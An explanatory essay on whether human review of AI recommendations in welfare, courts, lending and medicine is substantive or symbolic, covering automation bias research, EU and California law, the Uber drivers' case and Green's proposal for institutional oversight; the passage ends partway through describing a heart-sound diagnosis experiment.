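# Human Oversight of AI Recommendations: What Makes It Substantive Rather Than Symbolic

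## How an AI recommendation becomes an organisation's decision

An AI recommendation is an output that proposes a specific action, such as "deny" or "release". Under human oversight, a person, called the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation before the organisation acts on it. Welfare agencies, courts and hospitals make some of their decisions this way, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who propose oversight as a safeguard typically don't specify what it should consist of. The reviewer's approval may be a real check on the system or little more than a formality.

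### A refused claim

Joan Tully, an invented claimant, quit a packing job after her employer moved her to nights, and she has claimed unemployment benefit. She uploaded a photograph of a letter from her doctor advising against night work because of her epilepsy. Under the rules, a person who quits for a medical reason can still qualify.

The agency's system processes the typed fields of the form and the employer's statement, but not the photograph. It estimates an 82 per cent probability that Tully is ineligible. Managers have set the threshold at 70 per cent, and above that the screen shows "Refuse" and the system drafts a refusal letter.

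A front-line worker opens the case with thirty other cases waiting. He sees the word "Refuse", a one-line reason ("left work voluntarily") and the draft letter. The photograph is under a tab marked "attachments". He may open it, phone Tully, or change the outcome to "Pay". He can agree with one click, but to change the outcome he must enter a reason code, write a paragraph of explanation and refer the case to his supervisor.

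The supervisor sees the day's decisions in a table, with each worker's choice beside the system's recommendation. Matching rows go through together unless she pulls one out, but she must approve each differing row individually. She may send any case back. Tully's row matches, so it doesn't need individual approval, and the supervisor's screen doesn't show the doctor's letter.

The head of claims receives a batch of 240 letters to sign, with a cover sheet confirming that staff reviewed every case. He has the legal power to refuse to sign any of them, but he would have to ask for the file to learn about the epilepsy.

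Tully receives a refusal letter with a staff member's name at the foot. She can appeal within thirty days, but she cannot see that a system proposed the refusal, that its calculation left out her doctor's letter, or where managers set the threshold.

Three employees could have stopped the refusal, but only the front-line worker had the evidence within reach, and the other two could reasonably assume he had looked at it. Gaube and colleagues think it is often necessary to spread oversight over several people, provided that each has a defined task. They would also add someone to watch the system's results over weeks or months, which is nobody's job in Tully's case. They worry about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

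In 2026, Nevada's employment agency was preparing to have a Google-run tool draft rulings on unemployment appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. A referee, the state employee who conducts the hearing, must sign each ruling before it goes out. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide* reported that a reviewer who agrees with the draft signs it, and that if the reviewer disagrees, staff revise it and the agency investigates what happened. The investigation is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it also means that disagreeing creates more work than agreeing.

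### From prediction to recommendation

How much the worker in Tully's case really decides depends on what the agency shows him. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright (2025) sorts the possibilities into four categories, ordered from least to most reliant on algorithms. These categories carry over easily to benefits.

| Arrangement | What the worker would receive in Tully's case | Who picks the action |
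|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic input | Her form, the attachments and the employer's statement | The worker |
| Prediction | The same, plus "82% likely to be ineligible" | The worker |
| Prediction with a recommendation | The same, plus "Refuse" | The worker, with an answer already on the screen |
| Binding rule | Nothing; the letter goes out | The rule |

A prediction and a recommendation are different kinds of thing, though they may differ by only a single word on the screen. In Albright's account, a recommendation comes from a normative mapping of predictions to actions, and many different recommendations fit the same prediction. Someone chose the agency's 70 per cent threshold by weighing the harm of refusing eligible people against the cost of paying ineligible ones. Had the threshold been 90 per cent, Tully's screen would have shown "Pay" beside the same 82 per cent. The worker who reads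 "Refuse" may well mistake the choice of threshold for a finding about Tully. The same thing happens in lending. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how an algorithm predicts default, the firm recommends denial past some cut-off, and an employee often makes the final call.

Real systems do not always fit neatly into one row. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for staff to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports the department's assurance that a member of staff will always decide the case itself. The model's output is nearly a pure prediction, but for the claimant, being selected is already an action with its own burdens. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error.

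Most of the dispute about oversight concerns predictions that come with a recommendation. Workers who have no algorithmic input, or only a prediction, must decide for themselves. When a rule is binding, there is no reviewer, so people argue about the rule itself. A recommendation leaves the formal decision with a person, but the organisation has already named the answer it expects. The organisation can later attribute the decision to the worker, who can attribute it to the system.

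*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default, with a loss for departing from it. Suppose *a* is the loss from refusing an eligible claimant and *b* is the loss from paying an ineligible one. A worker who minimises expected loss pays whenever the chance of ineligibility is at most *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is one half if the two losses are equal. If the worker also faces a personal penalty *d* for paying an ineligible claimant against a "Refuse" recommendation, the cut-off after a "Refuse" drops to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*), which is one third if *a*, *b* and *d* are equal.

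Suppose the worker has read the doctor's letter and puts the chance that Tully is ineligible at 40 per cent. He would pay her if there were no penalty, but with the penalty he refuses her, even though he has not misread the evidence and thinks she probably qualifies. We can't infer from the algebra that such penalties exist, but judges in Kentucky did change their bail decisions when they were given recommendations in addition to the predictions they already had.

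A different objection concerns time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, accepts that people can oversee a narrow tool because they only have to judge whether its output makes sense in a context they know. It argues that when general-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, checking it properly means redoing the work, so the promised savings appear only to the extent that people check less thoroughly.

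Nevada's figures allow a rough test. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes and that review might add ten to thirty. A person working without it needs anything from ten minutes to several hours. The simplest appeals therefore gain nothing, and the savings come from the long ones, which are presumably the ones with the most evidence to check. The paper's argument seems too strong as a general rule, since some errors are much cheaper to find than to avoid. In testing, the Nevada tool sometimes referred to the wrong state law, which a referee can look up in a minute or two. It also failed to gather information from all the appeal documents, and to notice that, a referee has to go through the documents. (The agency's director said that both faults had been fixed.)

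### Automation bias and the human in the loop

An arrangement in which a recommendation takes effect only after a person has acted on it is usually called a human in the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields, each of which expects something different of the person. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise a consequential act; and in machine learning, to give responses that help train the model. Tully's worker could be doing all three with one click. If the agency retrains its system on his decisions, his unexamined "agree" will count as evidence that "Refuse" was correct.

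An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation. It is distinct from the authority to override. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, defines that authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. Everyone who handled Tully's claim had this authority in some form, but nobody used it.

One explanation for the silence is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. It can lead to a commission error, which is following a wrong automated instruction, as when the worker refuses Tully because the screen shows "Refuse", although the doctor's letter is one tab away. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A worker would make this error by paying a claimant who still drew a full-time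 wage, without checking the payroll record, because the system raised no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the same two terms for cars and missile systems.

The research began in the 1990s with cockpit automation, in a programme that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. Half had a monitoring aid that they knew could make mistakes, alongside gauges that they knew were accurate. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while those without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave six wrong directives, the students using it followed an average of 3.92.

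Two further results from that experiment make it harder to attribute the students' reliance on the aid to excessive faith in machines. The aided students followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94. They also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for students without the aid. Relying on the aid improved results on average but led to errors on the rare occasions when it was wrong, and organisations have reviewers to catch those errors.

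More accurate systems may make it harder for staff to keep checking. Another tool at the Department for Work and Pensions matches the health condition that a claimant enters to a standard list. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* reports that the first version found the right match 35 per cent of the time, so staff had to correct about two in every three. The current version is right 87 per cent of the time, which leaves about one in eight to correct. The department trains staff to check the result. They may need that training more now than when most matches were wrong and they had an obvious reason to keep looking for errors.

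### Two reviews with the same record

Oversight is substantive when the reviewer can change the outcome and does so more often when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. It is symbolic when the reviewer's approval is recorded but would have been given whatever the recommendation was. Some review is neither. For example, a worker who overrides recommendations at random changes many outcomes without making claimants any safer.

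The two can leave identical records, which makes them hard for an outside inspector to tell apart. Suppose two workers each review a claim that the system rightly recommends refusing. One opens the attachments and phones the employer before agreeing, while the other agrees without checking anything. Both files now contain the same entry, "reviewed by staff, recommendation accepted". The workers would decide a claim like Tully's differently, but even then the difference would come to light only if the claimant appealed. McKay notes the same asymmetry in lending and bail, where a mistake becomes visible when a borrower defaults or a released defendant disappears, but not when the decision-maker was too harsh.

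Asking reviewers whether they checked a recommendation won't necessarily establish that they did, because they may sincerely report checks they did not make. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights, and the pilots tended to "remember" cues that would have confirmed the automation's message but were never present.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve human control while weakening it, and warns that a recorded review may be little evidence that an organisation could have stopped a harm. A Lancet viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in Pakenham-Walsh's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), argues that in medicine, time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval.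 Neither source measures how much review is symbolic.

### What to do about it

Those who share the worry propose different remedies. One is to equip the reviewer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight is effective only if the person has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that fit the role, conditions similar to legal tests of meaningful review. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can do what such policies require and would oversee the institution instead, by making an agency justify its system in writing and win public approval before using it. The case for limiting overrides draws on *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they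 studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If the problem is the penalty for disagreeing, as in the model by McLaughlin and Spiess, the remedy is to change that penalty, for instance by having the system withhold its recommendation where it is least certain.

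## The view that a reviewer with authority, skill and time makes oversight real

Many regulators and legal scholars would blame Joan Tully's refusal on staffing and software rather than on human oversight in general. The worker had thirty other cases waiting and the doctor's letter was behind a tab, and the agency could change both. In this view, reviews fail for reasons an organisation can identify in advance, so failures under bad conditions are poor evidence of how reviewers would do under good ones.

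### Four requirements

Sarah Sterz and six colleagues from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology set out this view most systematically in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive four requirements from it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Changing one fact at a time in Tully's case shows what each requirement contributes.

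Causal power is the ability to affect the outcome that matters, which here is whether the agency pays Tully. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Suppose the worker reads the doctor's letter and selects "Pay", but the software restores "Refuse" overnight unless the supervisor confirms the change, and she never does. The refusal goes out even though he judged the case correctly. In the original case, the reason code and the paragraph of explanation make "Pay" unattractive, but it remains a real option. They affect the worker's motives and leave his causal power intact.

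Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide, including about the system as well as the claimant. A worker with the letter open in front of him still lacks it if he assumes that the system has already taken the attachments into account, because he will conclude from "Refuse" that the letter didn't help the claimant. He needs to know that the system ignores photographs, but not how it arrived at 82 per cent. The head of claims has causal power over all 240 letters but lacks epistemic access to any of the cases.

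Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Even with the doctor's letter on his main screen and an easy "Pay" button, the worker may well click "agree" before he has taken in Tully's claim if it comes after 199 correct refusals that day.

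A reviewer has fitting intentions if he means to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to everyone's interests. The worker might read the letter and believe it, but still refuse Tully because his manager ranks staff by the number of cases they close. (People suing the American insurer UnitedHealth allege that it disciplined staff who departed from an algorithm's predictions.) The worker might also be unsure that he could justify an override in the report he would have to write. Sterz and colleagues therefore hold that accountability can make a reviewer more careful, but can also make him agree with a recommendation he thinks is wrong. Bad intentions can do more damage than symbolic sign-off. A racist who oversees university admissions could constantly change outcomes by overriding high rankings for applicants of colour.

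On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so a reviewer is effective if and only if he is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This is awkward for organisations, because if Tully's agency excuses its worker because he couldn't have known about the letter, it concedes that its oversight was ineffective.

An experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people can tell when their role is nominal. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. This result is about how people felt, so it doesn't show that a real choice would have made them better at preventing crashes.

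Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", because overseeing a factory robot requires different things of a reviewer than overseeing a benefits system, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. This vagueness is a weakness because it makes the theory hard to refute. Whenever a well-equipped reviewer misses an error, a defender can reply that the reviewer's knowledge or attention must have been insufficient. The four requirements are useful for diagnosing a bad arrangement, but they are not a prediction that reviewers will succeed in a good one. The testable claim is that organisations can supply the requirements at a cost they are willing to bear.

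### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions authorised by another law. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person at the end of the process, because the article no longer applies once someone takes part. Guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 therefore require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

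The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision, and divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be in a position to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
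- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

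The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, so Tully would at least have learned that there was a system.

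She might not have gained much else. Sterz and colleagues noticed that Article 14 calls for an understanding of the system's output but does not mention its input, which is where Tully's problem lay. A worker could interpret "82 per cent" correctly and still refuse her, because the calculation left out her letter. Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring deployers to ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative, but this duty concerns data quality and would not give the reviewer the missing letter.

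Neither article binds anyone yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 8 July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include judging eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply will be covered only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If Tully lived in the EU, her agency could have more than three and a half years left to comply.

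The same regulation weakened a training duty already in force. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Britain has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further. It also permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation informs the person affected, lets them contest the decision and offers human intervention. A finding that a review was symbolic therefore has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU.

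California's privacy regulator has written a more concrete test, which businesses must apply to significant decisions from 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses that output and any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules don't cover welfare agencies, but Tully's worker would fail the test because he agreed without looking at the letter.

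| Requirement | GDPR guidelines | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to change the decision | Authority; ability to override or stop the system | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Epistemic access | Competence; consideration of all relevant data | Competence and training; understanding of the system's limits and output | Ability to interpret the output; analysis of other relevant information |
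| Self-control | Nothing specific | Awareness of automation bias | Nothing specific |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The laws are strongest on power and knowledge, which an organisation can document. None of them states how much time a reviewer should have, although the "support" in Article 26 could include time. Sterz and colleagues observe that the AI Act regulates people's actions rather than their intentions, and they hope that its heavy penalties will encourage compliance. Those penalties would fall mainly on organisations, so they would improve a reviewer's motives only if managers conveyed the need to comply.

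### The Uber drivers' case

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has applied Article 22 to a review that looked adequate on paper. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, ending their income from the app, and told them the decisions were final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes the process. Software called ERAF flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, according to the company, and its protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud.

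The Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021 that Uber's review process was human intervention. That conclusion is understandable, because two people considered each case, could clear a driver, and had instructions to look beyond the software. Uber had in effect described reviewers with causal power and a duty to acquire epistemic access.

On 4 April 2023, the Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. It did not object to the procedure as described, but it wanted evidence of what the reviewers had actually done. Uber maintained that its Kraków-based risk team investigated every case manually. According to the summary of the ruling in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block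 and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Uber's messages to the three drivers had not specified what they had done wrong, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked for their account.

The other driver lost on this point. Uber's message to that driver had described the conduct in question, and nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation. BDK Advokati reports that the court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible. It is reasonable to look for an interview, because it could have given the reviewers information the software didn't have, but it doesn't establish that they listened. By the same standard, a phone call to Tully might have satisfied the court even if the worker had already made up his mind.

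The finding also strengthened the drivers' claim to an explanation. Uber had refused to disclose how its fraud detection worked, arguing that this was a trade secret and that disclosure would help people evade detection. The court considered the refusal disproportionate given the effect of unexplained dismissals on workers, according to Fountain Court, the London barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. ADCU, the union that represented the drivers, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weights, in enough detail for the drivers to challenge them. The judgment was one of three on the same day about Uber and a rival company, Ola. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, that the court granted most of the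 drivers' requests for information.

Uber did not comply in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) reports that on 5 October the District Court held the company liable for a penalty of €4,000 a day, which had reached €584,000. According to Personnel Today, Uber argued in its defence that "very specific circumstances" had triggered the flags and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

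### Supplying what reviewers need

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the EU institutions' use of personal data, has drawn up a long list of measures for organisations that want to do better than this. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, adopts the four requirements of Sterz and her colleagues but doesn't leave individual reviewers to meet them alone.

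Most of its examples are of organisations that failed their reviewers. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check debt notices before they went to welfare recipients, but management set targets for the number of notices. The EDPS classifies this as a failure of intentions, since the staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrongful notices, at least in theory.

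Many of the organisational measures address such failures. Organisations should give reviewers stable contracts and reasonable hours, and more time for a judgement than for a simple classification. Reviewers must be able to override the system without fearing explicit or implicit consequences. Training should include cases in which the system was wrong, because research has found that exposure to them can reduce automation bias. When a harmful decision gets through, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the procedures and the interface allowed it, not only why the reviewer did.

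The paper also recommends the "four-eyes principle" for critical decisions, under which a second person either reviews the first person's decision or judges the case without knowing it. Tully's agency has a crude version of the review, in which the supervisor approves matching rows in bulk. Separate judgements would have cost more, but they would have given each worker a reason to open the attachments.

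On the technical side, the EDPS suggests that a welfare system should recognise files that don't fit its criteria, such as those with signs of undocumented hardship, and hand them to a person. This suggestion fits Tully's case almost exactly, and her agency could have applied a crude version by withholding "Refuse" from any file with an attachment that the system hadn't processed. The paper also recommends confidence scores, uncluttered screens and explanations of each output. It is cautious about explanations, citing an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

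Sterz and colleagues describe a more mathematical way to decide which cases a person should see, called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers instead of one, and its designers can guarantee that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The system acts alone when the set has one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. For some tasks, people choose more accurately when they are restricted to the set. In Tully's case, an uncertain system would show "Refuse or Pay", so the worker would have no default to agree with. But the guarantee is an average over many cases, so a system that ignores doctors' letters could still be confidently wrong about most of the people who send one.

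Keeping reviewers attentive is harder than giving them information. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and research into job design, links the four requirements to ordinary features of a good job. Reviewers who have mastered the job are more likely to know what they need to know. A stimulating task and some autonomy help them control their attention, and those who find the role meaningful are more likely to want to do it properly. On this view, if a reviewer's attention lapses by the two-hundredth claim of the day, the problem is the design of the job, and telling the reviewer to concentrate won't solve it.

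Each failed review in the examples lacked something, but this is weak evidence for the general view, because almost every workplace lacks something and a gap is easy to find after a failure. It would be better evidence if a service supplied what was missing and then caught more errors. The EDPS paper offers some experimental evidence of this kind, on training, but very little from working agencies.

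One of the EDPS's own examples counts against this view. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and another that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS concludes that an organisation's culture can undermine oversight. One could also conclude that an organisation that gains from a system's errors is unlikely to give its reviewers the right intentions, however good its training is. The EDPS does not think well-equipped reviewers are enough. It wants authorities to prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights, and it recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, similar to what Green proposes.

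### Requirements met on paper

An organisation can satisfy much of this by appointing and training a senior reviewer, writing an override procedure and providing an override button, all without changing a single decision. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked about their Article 26 duties tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. Regulators may struggle to prove them wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when a reviewer understands a system's limitations well enough.

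Defenders of the four requirements reply that outsiders can audit a review as they would audit accounts. The EDPS calls for regular external audits that examine the reviewers as well as the software, including how often they agree with it. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That rate alone doesn't show whether the officers reviewed the recommendations well. If the system were wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the officers departed from it in exactly those, they would have caught every error. An auditor would have to find out in which cases they departed from the recommendation and whether they were right to.

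The Uber judgment somewhat supports the reply. The Court of Appeal did roughly what an auditor would do: it set the protocols aside and asked for cases in which the reviewers had made a difference. A company that expects this question has a reason to keep records of its reviewers' work, and perhaps to make sure that they do real work. But the drivers had to sue before anyone asked the question, two years passed between the first ruling and the second, and a single interview was enough to satisfy the court in one driver's case. Regular audits could be faster and more demanding, but they could not guarantee a good result. If Green's doubts are justified, reviewers with authority, skill and time will fail honest audits too, and the defenders will have to say which requirement was missing.

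## The view that reviewers cannot reliably catch the system's errors

Some critics of human oversight argue that people are bad at judging when to trust a recommendation. They expect that Joan Tully's worker would still miss many of the system's errors even if the agency gave him an hour for each claim, put the doctor's letter on his main screen and rewarded him for careful work. Green, of the University of Michigan, makes this case at length. He objects to relying on one person's judgement at the moment when a system produces a particular recommendation, and would rather hold the people who chose the system responsible.

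### What 41 policies assume

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American risk assessments, either in criminal justice or in child welfare in Allegheny County, where staff use a score to help decide which families to investigate.

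Twenty of the documents, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Read literally, these restrictions don't apply if there is even a nominal reviewer. Green adds that officials already make the final decision in most of the controversial cases, such as bail and child welfare, so these laws don't cover those cases. Many of the laws also let people request human review after an automated decision, but some people won't know they can, and by then the decision has already harmed them.

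Another fourteen documents stress that officials keep the discretion to disagree. This helps only if officials know when to disagree, and Green cites a series of studies in which people followed inaccurate predictions and discounted accurate ones. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically for the worse. Too much deference and too much defiance sound like opposite faults, but we should expect both from people who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones. (Green does acknowledge a contrary result from Allegheny County, where screeners overrode many wrong scores.)

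The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input, by which they broadly mean that the reviewer has authority to override, understands the system and considers all the relevant information. None of them defines the word precisely. California's regulator has since written a definition, but it wouldn't satisfy Green, who doubts that these conditions make oversight effective. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and one experiment found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias also persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. In simulated cases, risk scores led judges and law students to give risk more weight relative to other factors, apparently without realising it.

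The argument behind these findings comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organisation adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check it. Green infers that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one.

That inference is sound when the reviewer and the system have the same information, but in Tully's case they don't. Her worker doesn't need to be good at prediction to see that a letter about epilepsy matters and that the system hasn't read it. Green would answer that people who have seen a recommendation don't weigh it reliably against other facts, so the worker might read the letter and still give it too little weight. That is an empirical claim, and it could be true of only some jobs.

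### How a weak check protects a bad system

Green also argues that requiring oversight can do harm, because policymakers who expect a reviewer to catch the system's errors have less reason to ask whether the system is fit to use.

Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it required a list of warnings to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one if it may only accompany sentences that judges would have reached anyway.

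The court's position is more defensible than that, because a score could be irrelevant to one sentencing decision and useful in another. But the court had no good way to check which kind of case this was. It had to rely on a judge's account of his own reasoning, and Green's evidence suggests that people don't notice when a score has influenced them.

The other harm is to accountability. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The software vendors and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called their investigative work "sloppy". But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the vendors had far more say over its use than the detective whom the department disciplined. Madeleine Elish calls someone in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". Green thinks that oversight lets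 institutions promote an algorithm's strengths and then play down its role when it is criticised. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

If a system needs frequent overrides, Green says, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This rule seems too strict where errors are easy to correct. Britain's tool for matching health conditions may well be worth having, even though staff must correct about one match in eight. The rule suits Detroit much better, because a wrong match there can put someone in jail.

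Part of Green's objection is that if reviewers caught every false match, facial recognition would become more accurate, and people who oppose the surveillance itself would find it harder to argue against. Experiments on reviewers cannot answer this part of the objection because it does not depend on error rates.

### Making the agency prove its case

Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions must justify it in writing. It must show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, and then assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous, open tests on the specific task, with a higher standard where mistakes do more harm.

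| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide; the algorithm assists only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide; the algorithm assists only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also produce evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running laboratory experiments first with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then with the agency's own practitioners. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

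In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have since 2018 needed the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he would adapt the process in which American regulators publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them.

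Tully's agency would have had to give its workers a set of claims with known answers before it switched the system on. If some of those claims had evidence in an attachment, the agency would probably have discovered that busy workers don't open the attachments tab. It could then have moved the tab, changed the system or abandoned the plan before refusing anyone.

The proposal's obvious weakness is that a council could approve a long technical report as casually as the worker clicked "agree". Green concedes that getting the public properly involved is an unsolved problem. He would still allow human reviewers, but would presume they are ineffective until an agency shows otherwise, so his plan depends heavily on what experiments find.

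### What reviewers do when the advice is wrong

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this view directly in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The group was less senior than "physicians" suggests, since 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

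Participants were told that the AI had scored 96 per cent in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers so that its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, then zero. In the last ten, they also paired each recording with a picture of a different one, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others heard the sound and classified it first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Making people judge first is a common form of cognitive forcing, which requires reviewers to think for themselves. It also let the researchers measure how well people did unaided.

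When the AI was right nine times out of ten, participants scored 81 per cent, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. When it was always wrong, they scored 58 per cent. Because there were only two possible answers, they must have accepted about 42 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

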